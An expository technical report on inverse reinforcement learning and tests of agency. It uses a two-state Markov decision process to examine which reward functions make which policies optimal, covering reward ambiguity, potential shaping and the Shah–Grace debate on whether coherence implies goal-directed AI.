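# Policies that are optimal for many reward functions, and what this means for tests of agency

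## Policies, rewards and a two-state environment

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn to act well from a numerical signal, the reward. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each step from one situation to the next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a reward function when no other policy collects more reward over time. Engineers normally write a reward function that expresses what they want, then search for a policy that maximises it. An observer can also do the reverse, starting from a system's behaviour and looking for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.

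The backward direction suggests a test of agency, by which most authors mean roughly a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. If rewards express goals, and some reward function makes a system's behaviour optimal, then the system would seem to be pursuing a goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), states the first premise as the "reward hypothesis", that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number received over time.

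Being optimal for some reward function doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, because every behaviour is optimal when the reward is always zero. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can say that its goal is to set the room to 20°, and can also say that a rock's goal is to roll down a hill. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the same point about causal models. If any utility function is allowed, any mechanism in the model can pass for an agent, and modelling it as maximising a constant yields neither false nor informative predictions.

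We can simply exclude the zero reward, but policies and rewards still do not match one to one. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, considered counting a policy as coherent when it is optimal for some "simple" reward function. They ran into the difficulty that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal, and a single reward can leave several policies tied for best. If behaviour counts as agentic when it is optimal for some reward, being optimal for a thousand might mean that it serves many purposes, or only that it is easy to find rewards that fit it.

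Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. The candidates they mention include a preference for simple rewards and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to ask how useful it is to explain the system by its goals. To compare such principles, we first need to know exactly which policies are optimal for which rewards, and a two-state environment is big enough to show most of what can happen.

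### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and rules that give the probability of each next state. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. In both states the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. If the robot searches when the battery is high, the battery stays high with some fixed probability and otherwise drops to low. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. In this example, the robot's earlier route affects what happens next only through the battery's remaining charge.

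Textbooks usually include the reward in the definition of an MDP. To find which rewards fit a given policy, it is easier to separate the reward from the environment and vary it while the environment stays fixed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the environment without the reward an MDP without reward, and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the same object. Below, "MDP" means the environment alone unless a reward is mentioned.

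An MDP is deterministic when each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. The running example is a deterministic MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions in each, "stay" and "move". The "stay" action is a self-loop, meaning that it leaves the system in its current state, while "move" takes it to the other state.

A policy here assigns one fixed action to each state, so two choices in A and two in B give four policies. The general definition also allows policies that choose at random, but leaving them out loses little because every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise.

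| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | Path from A | Path from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay everywhere | stay | stay | A, A, A, … | B, B, B, … |
| always move | move | move | A, B, A, … | B, A, B, … |
| go to A | stay | move | A, A, A, … | B, A, A, … |
| go to B | move | stay | A, B, B, … | B, B, B, … |

Such a list soon becomes too long to write out. Xu and Rivera ran experiments on environments with ten states and four actions in each state. These environments are still tiny, but each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies.

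### Return, value and optimality

To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discounted return of a path is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = ½, a reward of 1 at every step gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and in general a constant reward of 1 gives 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting the sum would grow for ever.

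Suppose the reward depends only on the state, with a reward of a for each time step in A and b for each step in B, including the first step. Take a = 1, b = 0 and γ = ½. A system that starts in B and follows "go to A" receives 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so its return is 0 + ½ + ¼ + … = 1.

The value function of a policy lists the expected return from each starting state. Summing a series every time is unnecessary, because the values of neighbouring states are tied together by the Bellman equation. In a deterministic environment with state rewards it reads

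V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state to which the policy leads from s. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state. For "always move" this gives V(A) = 1 + ½V(B) and V(B) = 0 + ½V(A). Putting the second into the first yields V(A) = 1 + ¼V(A), hence V(A) = 4/3 and V(B) = 2/3. The other three policies go the same way.

| Policy (a = 1, b = 0, γ = ½) | Value from A | Value from B |
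|---|---|---|
| stay everywhere | 2 | 0 |
| always move | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| go to A | 2 | 1 |
| go to B | 1 | 0 |

Sutton and Barto's chapter defines one policy as at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high from every state, so some pairs of policies can't be ranked. For example, "stay everywhere" has a higher value than "always move" from A (2 against 4/3) but a lower value from B (0 against 2/3). An optimal policy is at least as good as all the others, and a finite MDP always has one. Here it is "go to A", the only policy with the highest value from both states.

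A problem can have several optimal policies. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a five-by-five grid with two special cells. Within each special cell, all four moves give the same reward (10 in the first cell, 5 in the second) and lead to the same place. The choice of move in those two cells makes no difference, so the grid has at least 4 × 4 = 16 optimal policies. They all share one value function, as optimal policies for the same problem always do.

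*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the optimal-policy set as all the policies that are optimal for a given reward function and discount factor. The definition includes the discount factor, γ, because changing it can change which policies are optimal. In an exercise in the textbook, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. One round trip is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so left is optimal when γ is below ½, right is optimal when it is above ½, and both are optimal at exactly ½.

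### The optimal-policy sets of the two-state environment

The result for a = 1 and b = 0 extends to all state rewards, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Write V\*(A) and V\*(B) for the values under an optimal policy. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the best value that any action can reach. From A the system can be in A or in B one step later, and from B it has the same two options. The best reachable value is thus the same number from both states, the larger of V\*(A) and V\*(B). Call it M:

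V\*(A) = a + γM

V\*(B) = b + γM

Subtracting the second line from the first gives V\*(A) − V\*(B) = a − b. If a exceeds b, A is the more valuable state, so the only optimal policy is "go to A", which stays in A and moves in B. If b exceeds a, the only optimal policy is "go to B". If a and b are equal, the two states have equal value, so every action is equally good and all four policies are optimal.

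The set of optimal policies does not depend on the size of the difference between the two rewards, or on the discount factor γ as long as γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Rewards of 1.001 and 1 have the same optimal policies as rewards of 1000 and −1000. At γ = 0, only the reward in the starting state counts, and no action can change it, so all four policies tie. At γ = 1, the infinite sum of rewards may not converge. Some authors give the reward on arrival, so the starting state gives no reward at the start. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, this changes the returns but not the ranking of policies from each state.

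| State rewards | stay everywhere | always move | go to A | go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | – | – | optimal | – |
| b > a | – | – | – | optimal |
| a = b | optimal | optimal | optimal | optimal |

Each row gives the set of optimal policies for one kind of reward, and each set contains either one policy or all four. The last row holds the trivial rewards, for which every policy is optimal. No set contains exactly two policies, such as "stay everywhere" and "always move". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) has a general result that excludes this pair. The optimal policies are always exactly those that take an optimal action in every state. If "stay everywhere" and "always move" are both optimal, then staying and moving are both optimal in A and in B, so the two mixed policies are optimal as well.

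Each column gives the rewards for which one policy is optimal. "Go to A" is optimal whenever a is at least as large as b, which includes the pairs (1, 0), (7, 3), (−2, −50) and infinitely many others. If we learn that a system follows "go to A" and that this policy is optimal for its reward, we learn only that a is at least as large as b. "Stay everywhere" and "always move" are also optimal for infinitely many rewards, such as (0, 0) and (5, 5), but all of those are trivial. Counting the rewards therefore doesn't distinguish the policies, and one has to look at which rewards they are.

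If agency required only that a policy be optimal for some reward, all four policies would pass. If the reward also had to be non-trivial, "go to A" and "go to B" would pass, while the policy that always stays put and the one that moves back and forth would fail. This second result is close to what most people would have said beforehand, but it depends on requiring a policy to be optimal from every state and on letting the reward depend only on the state.

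### Optimality from one start state

Skalse and colleagues judge a policy by a single number, its expected return when the start state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Suppose that A and B each have probability ½, with a = 1, b = 0 and γ = ½ as before. Averaging the two columns of values gives 1 for "stay everywhere", 1 for "always move", 1½ for "go to A" and ½ for "go to B". "Go to A" is again the best policy. An optimal policy always has the highest average, because it has the highest value from every state, and a policy with a lower value from at least one possible start state has a lower average.

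The agreement ends when one of the states has no chance of being the start. Let the system always begin in A. Only the first column of values now counts, and "stay everywhere" ties with "go to A" at 2. The two policies differ in what they do in B, and neither ever gets there. For general rewards the table becomes:

| State rewards, start in A only | stay everywhere | always move | go to A | go to B |
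|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | optimal | – | optimal | – |
| b > a | – | – | – | optimal |
| a = b | optimal | optimal | optimal | optimal |

When b exceeds a, "go to B" is still the only optimal policy, because it is the only one that leaves A and then remains in B. Skalse and colleagues assume that all states are reachable, but this does not restore the earlier table, because B is reachable from A even though the "stay everywhere" policy never moves there.

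Optimality from the start state ignores mistakes that never reduce the reward, which is often sensible. Sutton and Barto mention TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which plays with exceptional skill even though it might make very bad decisions in positions that never occur against experts. It would be strange to call it a weak player for that reason. But when we say that a system has a goal, we are usually also predicting what it will do after a disturbance. If pushed into B, a system that follows "go to A" returns to A, while one that follows "stay everywhere" remains in B. An observer who only watches undisturbed runs from A sees the same history in both cases and cannot tell the systems apart. If the system started in B instead, the start-state definition would make "stay everywhere" optimal for the opposite rewards, those with b greater than a. This is too lenient for a test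 of goals, so "optimal" without qualification will mean optimal from every state.

### Rewards on states and rewards on transitions

A transition reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, so unlike a state reward, it can vary with how the agent reaches or leaves a state. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a transition reward is one number for each pair of state and action. In the two-state environment, this gives four numbers (for staying in A, moving from A, staying in B and moving from B), compared with two for a state reward. State rewards are the special case in which both actions in A give reward a and both actions in B give reward b.

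Letting rewards depend on transitions changes which policies can be optimal for nontrivial rewards. Suppose every move has reward 1, every stay has reward 0, and γ = ½. "Always move" then has a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 from either state. The other three policies make at most one move before they settle, so none has a return above 1. The circular policy, which was optimal only for trivial state rewards, is now the unique optimal policy for a nontrivial reward. With transition rewards, every policy is optimal for some nontrivial reward.

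A reward for moving sometimes only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain, but it can also describe a goal. We would say that a night watchman has a goal, for example, even if his job is just to keep walking between two gates. Xu and Rivera allow rewards on both states and transitions, and a claim about policies that are optimal for "a reward" can be true for one kind and false for the other.

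### What "coherent" means

Authors who write about these tests often call a policy "coherent", but they don't all mean the same thing. Xu, Ngo and Soto measure coherence by how much more likely a policy is to come up when drawing a random reward and then a policy optimal for it than when drawing a policy at random. This report calls that quantity the coherence ratio. Xu and Rivera call the same ratio goal-directedness. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a follow-up to the first post, defines the two terms separately.

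*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a stricter condition, in which only the state at a final time has value and there is no reward before then. A policy has final-state coherence if it is optimal for some assignment of these values in which they are not all equal. The two-state environment comes from a comment on Xu, Ngo and Soto's post, which described a policy that prefers moving from A to B over staying in A, and also prefers moving from B to A over staying in B. If there is no reward along the way, the first preference implies that B has a higher value than A, and the second implies the opposite.

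AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses a third meaning, in which an actor's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An actor can be incoherent in this sense even if an outside observer can rationalise its behaviour. For example, two people who both walk back and forth between A and B differ in coherence if one likes walking and the other wants to be in A but keeps leaving it. Their policies are identical, so no test that takes only the policy and the environment as input can distinguish them.

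## Why every policy is optimal for some reward

For any policy in any finite MDP, there are two easy ways to construct a reward that makes it optimal. The first is to set the reward to zero everywhere, which *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) calls a degenerate solution because it makes every other policy optimal too.

The second recipe defines the reward from the policy. The reward is 0 when the system takes the action that the policy prescribes in its current state, and −1 when it takes any other action. The policy then has a return of 0 from every state, which is the highest possible return. A policy that chooses differently in some state gets −1 when it starts there and cannot make up the loss, because no reward is positive. The original policy is therefore the only optimal one. For "stay everywhere", the reward is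 0 for staying and −1 for moving. For "go to A", it is 0 for staying in A or moving from B, and −1 for moving from A or staying in B.

This argument makes no assumptions about the environment, so it holds even when actions have random effects. It requires a transition reward, because a state reward can't penalise one action in a state without penalising the other.

The policy remains the only optimal one for every reward function close enough to the one in the second recipe, so someone could choose such a reward by chance. Suppose that each number in the recipe changes by at most ε. Following the policy then gives a reward of at least −ε per step, so its return from any state is at least −ε/(1 − γ). A system that departs from the policy once and then goes back to it gets at most −1 + ε for the departure and at most ε at each later step, for a total return of at most −1 + ε/(1 − γ). The policy's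 return is higher as long as ε is smaller than (1 − γ)/2. By the Bellman optimality equation, a policy that beats every single departure from every state also beats every other policy.

With γ = ½, the limit on ε is ¼. "Stay everywhere" is still the only optimal policy if every stay gives a reward strictly between −¼ and ¼ and every move gives one strictly between −1¼ and −¾. At the limit itself, another policy can do equally well. Suppose staying gives −¼ in A and ¼ in B, and moving from A to B gives −¾. Then staying in A for ever is worth −½, and moving to B and staying there is worth −¾ + ½ × ½, which is also −½.

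The rewards just described fill a four-dimensional box, and each of the four policies has its own box. In Xu and Rivera's ten-state environments, a reward function consists of 40 numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Each of the million or so policies is the only optimal one in some region of this 40-dimensional space. A reward function with all 40 numbers drawn at random could fall in any of these regions, though some may be much larger than others.

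### The rewards that fit a given policy

The recipes produce examples of rewards that fit a policy, but not the complete set. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They wanted to train machines from expert demonstrations and to find out which reward a natural system is optimising. Both aims rest on the assumption that the system optimises something, so their method was not meant to establish whether it does.

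Their result for finite environments concerns state rewards. Fix an environment and a policy, and let V be the policy's value function. Taking some action in state s and following the policy afterwards is worth

R(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action makes this quantity at least as large as any other action does. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simplify this condition. The reward R(s) is the same for all actions in s, and γ multiplies the second term for all of them, so both drop out of the comparison. The expected V of the next state must therefore be at least as high under the policy's action as under any other.

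This is not yet a condition on the rewards, because V itself depends on them. Write R for the list of state rewards and P for the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of each next state under the policy. The Bellman equation then reads V = R + γPV, and solving it for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. If Pₐ is the matrix of next-state probabilities for an alternative action a, the condition becomes

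(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every a, with one inequality for each state. The environment and the policy fix all the matrices, so every inequality is linear in the unknown rewards. A computer can check whether a reward fits without first working out the best policy for it.

The solutions form a cone, which means that multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution. This scales the left-hand side of each inequality without changing its sign. The sum of two solutions is also a solution, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. The cone always contains the constant rewards, which give every state the same value and so turn each inequality into 0 ≥ 0.

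For "go to A" in the two-state environment, the Bellman equation gives V(A) = a/(1 − γ) and V(B) = b + γa/(1 − γ), so V(A) − V(B) = a − b. For the policy to be optimal, staying in A must be at least as good as moving to B, and moving from B to A must be at least as good as staying in B. Both conditions require V(A) ≥ V(B), which is equivalent to a ≥ b.

The policy "stay everywhere" has V(A) = a/(1 − γ) and V(B) = b/(1 − γ). Staying in A is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B), so a ≥ b, and staying in B is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A), so b ≥ a. Both conditions hold only when a = b. If we plot a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the cone for "go to A" is the half-plane on and below the diagonal, while the cone for "stay everywhere" is the diagonal itself.

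Komanduru and Honorio use this geometry to classify inverse problems. Some rewards make "go to A" strictly better than the alternatives, but "stay everywhere" can at best tie with them. They also list a case in which only the zero reward makes the policy optimal, but this can't happen because constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities. Moving to transition rewards also removes the problems where the policy can only tie, because the immediate reward no longer drops out of the comparison. The box around the second recipe then gives every policy a cone with an interior.

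### Choosing one reward from the cone

Ng and Russell called the large number of solutions "degeneracy" and proposed two criteria for choosing among them, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. First, they maximised the margin between the policy's action and the next best action, summed over all states, so that the reward would clearly separate the observed policy from its rivals. Second, they favoured small rewards by subtracting a penalty equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The problem is linear, so standard linear programming solves it efficiently.

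Their gridworld experiments, in which a system moves between the cells of a grid, included a reward function with only one rewarded state. As they raised λ, the estimated reward became simpler. This is an early use of the idea that an observer should prefer the simple reward, although "simple" here means only that the reward's values are small and mostly zero.

The two-state environment shows what the criteria do in a case small enough to solve by hand. For "go to A" the margin is a − b in each state. With rewards capped at 1 in absolute value, the programme maximises

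2(a − b) − λ(|a| + |b|).

If λ is below 2, the solution is a = 1 and b = −1. If λ is above 2, the penalty on each unit of reward exceeds what it adds to the margin, so the solution is the zero reward. A reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, which most people would call the simplest description of "go to A", is a solution only at λ = 2, where it ties with many others, including zero. A preference for small rewards therefore has to be limited, because the smallest reward, zero, makes every policy optimal.

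For "stay everywhere", the constraint a = b makes the margin zero, so any positive penalty selects the zero reward. The same happens for "always move". The largest achievable margin could serve as a crude test of agency, which "go to A" and "go to B" would pass and the other two policies would fail. With transition rewards, all four would pass, because the second recipe gives each a margin of 1 in both states.

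Komanduru and Honorio reversed the problem by requiring a margin of at least 1 for every alternative action and looking for the smallest rewards that achieve it. For "go to A", the smallest possible total of absolute values is 1, and the pairs (1, 0), (0, −1) and (½, −½) all reach it, so the observer still has to choose among them. For "stay everywhere", there is no solution. They compared this method with Ng and Russell's on random environments, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each, all of which allowed a reward that made the policy strictly optimal. Both methods used transition probabilities estimated from samples. Given enough samples, the newer method's reward made the original policy optimal in the true environment in almost all trials, while the older method's did so far less often. Both methods look for rewards that fit the policy in the estimated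 environment, so how one chooses among those rewards can determine whether the chosen reward still fits after a small change in the environment.

Larger changes to the environment can give two rewards different optimal policies even if they had the same one originally. Consider two rewards that both explain "go to A". One gives 1 in A and 0 in B. The other comes from the second recipe and gives −1 for pressing "move" in A or "stay" in B. Suppose the buttons are then swapped, so that "stay" moves the system and "move" keeps it where it is. A system that is optimal for the first reward changes its button presses and still ends up in A. A system that is optimal for the second presses the same buttons as before, so it now goes to B and stays there. Someone who has observed a system only in the original environment can't tell which of the two it is.

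The example illustrates why Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat the choice of reward as a problem of generalisation. Rewards that explain the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new setting, so they propose using the centroid, or central point, of the set of rewards that fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an approach that estimates the whole set instead of selecting one reward. Cao and colleagues use more evidence to narrow the set. They show that, in a variant of the problem with entropy regularisation, which favours some randomness in behaviour, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity.

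### Shah's argument about coherence

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a version of the second recipe to criticise a common argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. The argument starts from the fact that someone who would pay a penny to go from A to B, and another penny to go back, can end up where they began with less money. Coherence arguments conclude from such cases that an agent does best by giving consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximising their expected sum. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes part of this precise by showing that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising an expected utility. Some people inferred that a very capable system, which would presumably avoid obvious waste, would maximise expected utility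 and would therefore be goal-directed.

Shah replied that maximising expected utility does not restrict behaviour. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. Suppose its utility function is 1 if it does whatever it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. Every twitch then maximises its utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that, whatever history an observer sees, the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

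This is the recipe that copies the policy into the reward, except that it uses histories instead of states and shifts the rewards by 1. Using histories makes the recipe more general. For example, a system that stays in A for two steps, moves, stays in B for two steps and moves back does not follow a policy in the sense used here, because in the same state it sometimes stays and sometimes moves. If each state includes a record of everything that has happened so far, the system does follow a policy and the recipe applies. The shift matters only if a run can end. Suppose γ = 0.9 and obeying the policy would end the run. With rewards of 1 for obeying and 0 for disobeying, the system gets a total of 1 if it obeys, but a discounted total of 9 if it disobeys once and then gets 1 at every later step. With rewards of 0 and −1, disobeying would lower its total.

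*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the argument in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply that a system is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Other critics reply that coherence arguments were always about distant outcomes, which would exclude utility functions that assign a value to each twitch.

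Shah's conclusion was narrower than some of his readers assumed. In the discussion under the AI Impacts post, he explained that he was objecting to the step from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He thought the coherence argument worked if one assumes that an agent cares about reasonably simple things, but that assumption already puts goals among the premises. His point limited which arguments could support an estimate of how likely goal-directed AI is, but he did not think it alone should greatly change anyone's estimate.

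### Grace's reply

Grace's reply, which AI Impacts published in March 2021, makes two points. The first is that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, while what matters in practice is probability. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely than others.

The second part uses Grace's sense of coherence, which depends on a system's actual preferences as well as its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it had for $5. Some utility function ranks exactly this sequence of purchases highest. But if the program simply wants its user to have a good membership and keep their money, and it weighs these aims inconsistently from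 one purchase to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency. A competitor without this fault would have an advantage.

Grace further suggests that such changes tend to make a system more goal-directed. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, and unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so more effectively pursue whatever it wanted before. But she cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, that humans have remained incoherent in well-known ways, and that a system without anything like preferences might not be affected at all.

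Richard Ngo objected in the same discussion that the reply depends on internal preferences but leaves them undefined. In a footnote, Grace suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's criticism still applies. Grace's best answer is an example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the difference between them is real and affects what will happen later. That difference is easy to see only because each car contains two people whose wishes we already know how to identify. In an unfamiliar system, someone would first have to find the parts that correspond to the partners.

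So Shah's argument holds as a criticism of tests that look only at a policy and its environment. Grace's point about probability also holds, and it suggests asking how likely a policy is for a system with some typical kind of preference, which is a better question than whether any preference could explain it. Her further claim, that becoming coherent usually means becoming more goal-directed, depends a good deal on which preferences a system starts with. She expects AI systems to start out caring about fairly ordinary things, such as money and clicks.

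The two-state environment can show this dependence if each move costs a fee c. Suppose a system that values only money and the state it is in keeps moving back and forth. Leaving a state makes sense only if the other state is better by enough to cover the fee. This can't be true of both states, so "always move" can't be optimal for any such preferences. The pressure Grace describes would push the system away from that policy. The policy that replaces it depends on how much the system cares about the difference between the states. With γ = ½, moving once from B to A and staying there brings an extra a − b at every later step, which is worth a − b in total. If that exceeds c, the system will adopt "go to A". If a and b differ by less than c in either direction, the only optimal policy is "stay everywhere".

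## Which rewards and which sets of policies go together

The cones of different policies overlap, since they all contain the constant rewards. We can instead sort the rewards by the policies they make optimal, to see exactly what we can learn about a reward from behaviour.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to group reward functions. One chooses something that can be computed from a reward function, such as its optimal-policy set, and puts two rewards in the same group if they give the same result. Every reward belongs to exactly one group, and together the groups form an "invariance partition". For state rewards in the two-state environment, the optimal-policy set produces three groups: a > b, b > a, and a = b. Someone who learns the optimal-policy set learns only which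 group the reward belongs to.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. An engineer who wants a machine to act optimally in the same environment can use any reward from the right group, so confusing (1, 0) with (7, 3) does no harm. Someone who wants to know how high a fee the system would pay to reach A has to distinguish them. Data are good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that fit the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. A test of agency has to at least separate trivial rewards from the others. The optimal-policy set is good enough for that, because the trivial rewards, those with a = b, form their own group.

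### What a single optimal policy reveals

An observer usually sees one policy rather than the whole set. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer can learn just as much from one policy if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. Such a system with a = b would sometimes stay and sometimes move in each state, so anyone who watched long enough would see that neither action was better. An observer learns less from a system that breaks ties by always choosing the same action, because if it follows "go to A", its reward could have a > b or a = b.

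In this second case the rewards do not fall into groups. The rewards (1, 0) and (0, 0) share the optimal policy "go to A", and (0, 0) and (0, 1) share "go to B", but (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no optimal policy in common. Skalse and colleagues therefore assume that the observed policy uses all the optimal actions. If it doesn't, they argue, little harm follows. The observer will infer a reward under which some optimal actions look inferior, but never one that makes an inferior action optimal, so a machine trained on the inferred reward still acts well.

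The same defence doesn't work for a test of agency. Suppose a system has a reward of zero and happens to move at every step. An observer who assumes that an indifferent system would vary its choices will conclude that this one strictly prefers moving, and will credit it with a non-trivial transition reward. This mistake is harmless if the aim is to copy the behaviour, but a test of agency should prevent it.

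They also need to assume that the policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions. Otherwise a system that is indifferent between two actions could choose one of them with a probability whose decimal digits encode its entire reward function.

### Scaling and potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never affect which policies are optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one of them. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. Whenever the system goes from s to s′, the reward changes by

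γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step subtracts the potential of the state the system leaves from its reward and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters. Staying in a state counts as leaving it and entering it again.

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … these changes add up to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each later term cancels with its neighbour, so the return falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the system does. All policies starting from a given state lose the same amount, so comparisons between them do not change. Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, in which every state has the potential −k/(1 − γ).

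Engineers use shaping to give a learning system hints without changing the behavior it should end up learning. Shaping can also make a trivial reward look like a goal. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere, γ = 0.9, and the potential is 1 on A and 0 on B.

| Transition | Calculation | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
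| B to B | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |

All four policies are still optimal with these rewards, although most people would read the numbers as a wish to be in A, since entering A gives 0.9 and leaving it gives −1. Staying in A gives −0.1 per step. If a system starts in B, enters A and stays there, it receives 0.9 followed by penalties worth −0.9 at the start, so its return is 0, the same as for staying in B. From A, staying forever returns −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and so does leaving at once and staying in B. "Always move" also returns −1 from A and 0 from B.

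A test that excludes only zero or constant rewards would therefore fail to exclude this one. Recognising a trivial transition reward requires checking whether some potential turns the zero reward into it. In the two-state environment, let staying in A give p and staying in B give r. The reward is trivial only if moving from A gives (p − γr)/(1 − γ) and moving from B gives (r − γp)/(1 − γ). A state reward is trivial only if it is constant, because it gives the same number for staying and moving, and the two conditions then force p = r.

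These four numbers make every policy optimal only when the discount factor γ is 0.9. At any other γ, shaping with the same potential accounts for the four numbers except for an extra 0.9 − γ on each step that ends in A. When γ is below 0.9, this remainder is positive and the only optimal policy is "go to A". When γ is above 0.9, it is negative and the only optimal policy is "go to B".

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this relation to the one between syntax and meaning in language. A reward function is like a string of words, and its meaning is a preference among policies. Different reward functions can have the same meaning, and a reward of 7 expresses no preference until we settle how rewards combine over time, here with the discount factor γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024)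 considers noisy agents that may discount the future in some other way. If such an agent discounts the next step by anything other than γ, then for any reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. An observer therefore cannot work out which policy is optimal under γ from any amount of data from that agent.

Shaping also changes how many entries of a reward are zero, which matters to anyone who uses sparsity as a measure of simplicity. The zero reward has no non-zero entries, while its disguised version has three out of four. For a non-trivial case, take the reward 1 in A and 0 in B, again with γ = 0.9. The optimal values are 10 from A and 9 from B, and using them as potentials gives

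- A to A: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- A to B: 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9
- B to A: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- B to B: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9

Apart from the factor of 0.9, this is the reward defined directly from the policy "go to A", with 0 for obeying it and −1 for disobeying. The same construction turns any reward into one that gives 0 for optimal actions and a negative number for all others. So a reward that most people would accept as a goal is equivalent to one that seems only to redescribe the behaviour. The two rank all policies identically from every state, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed.

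### All the rewards with the same optimal policies

Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that share a given set of optimal policies, including those that scaling and shaping do not produce. In a deterministic environment, such a reward can be built from any choice of a number Ψ(s) for each state, which becomes that state's optimal value. An action that leads from s to s′ gets a reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) if it should be optimal, and less than that if it should not. Ψ then satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, and only the chosen actions reach the maximum. Conversely, any reward with these optimal actions has this form, with its own optimal value function as Ψ.

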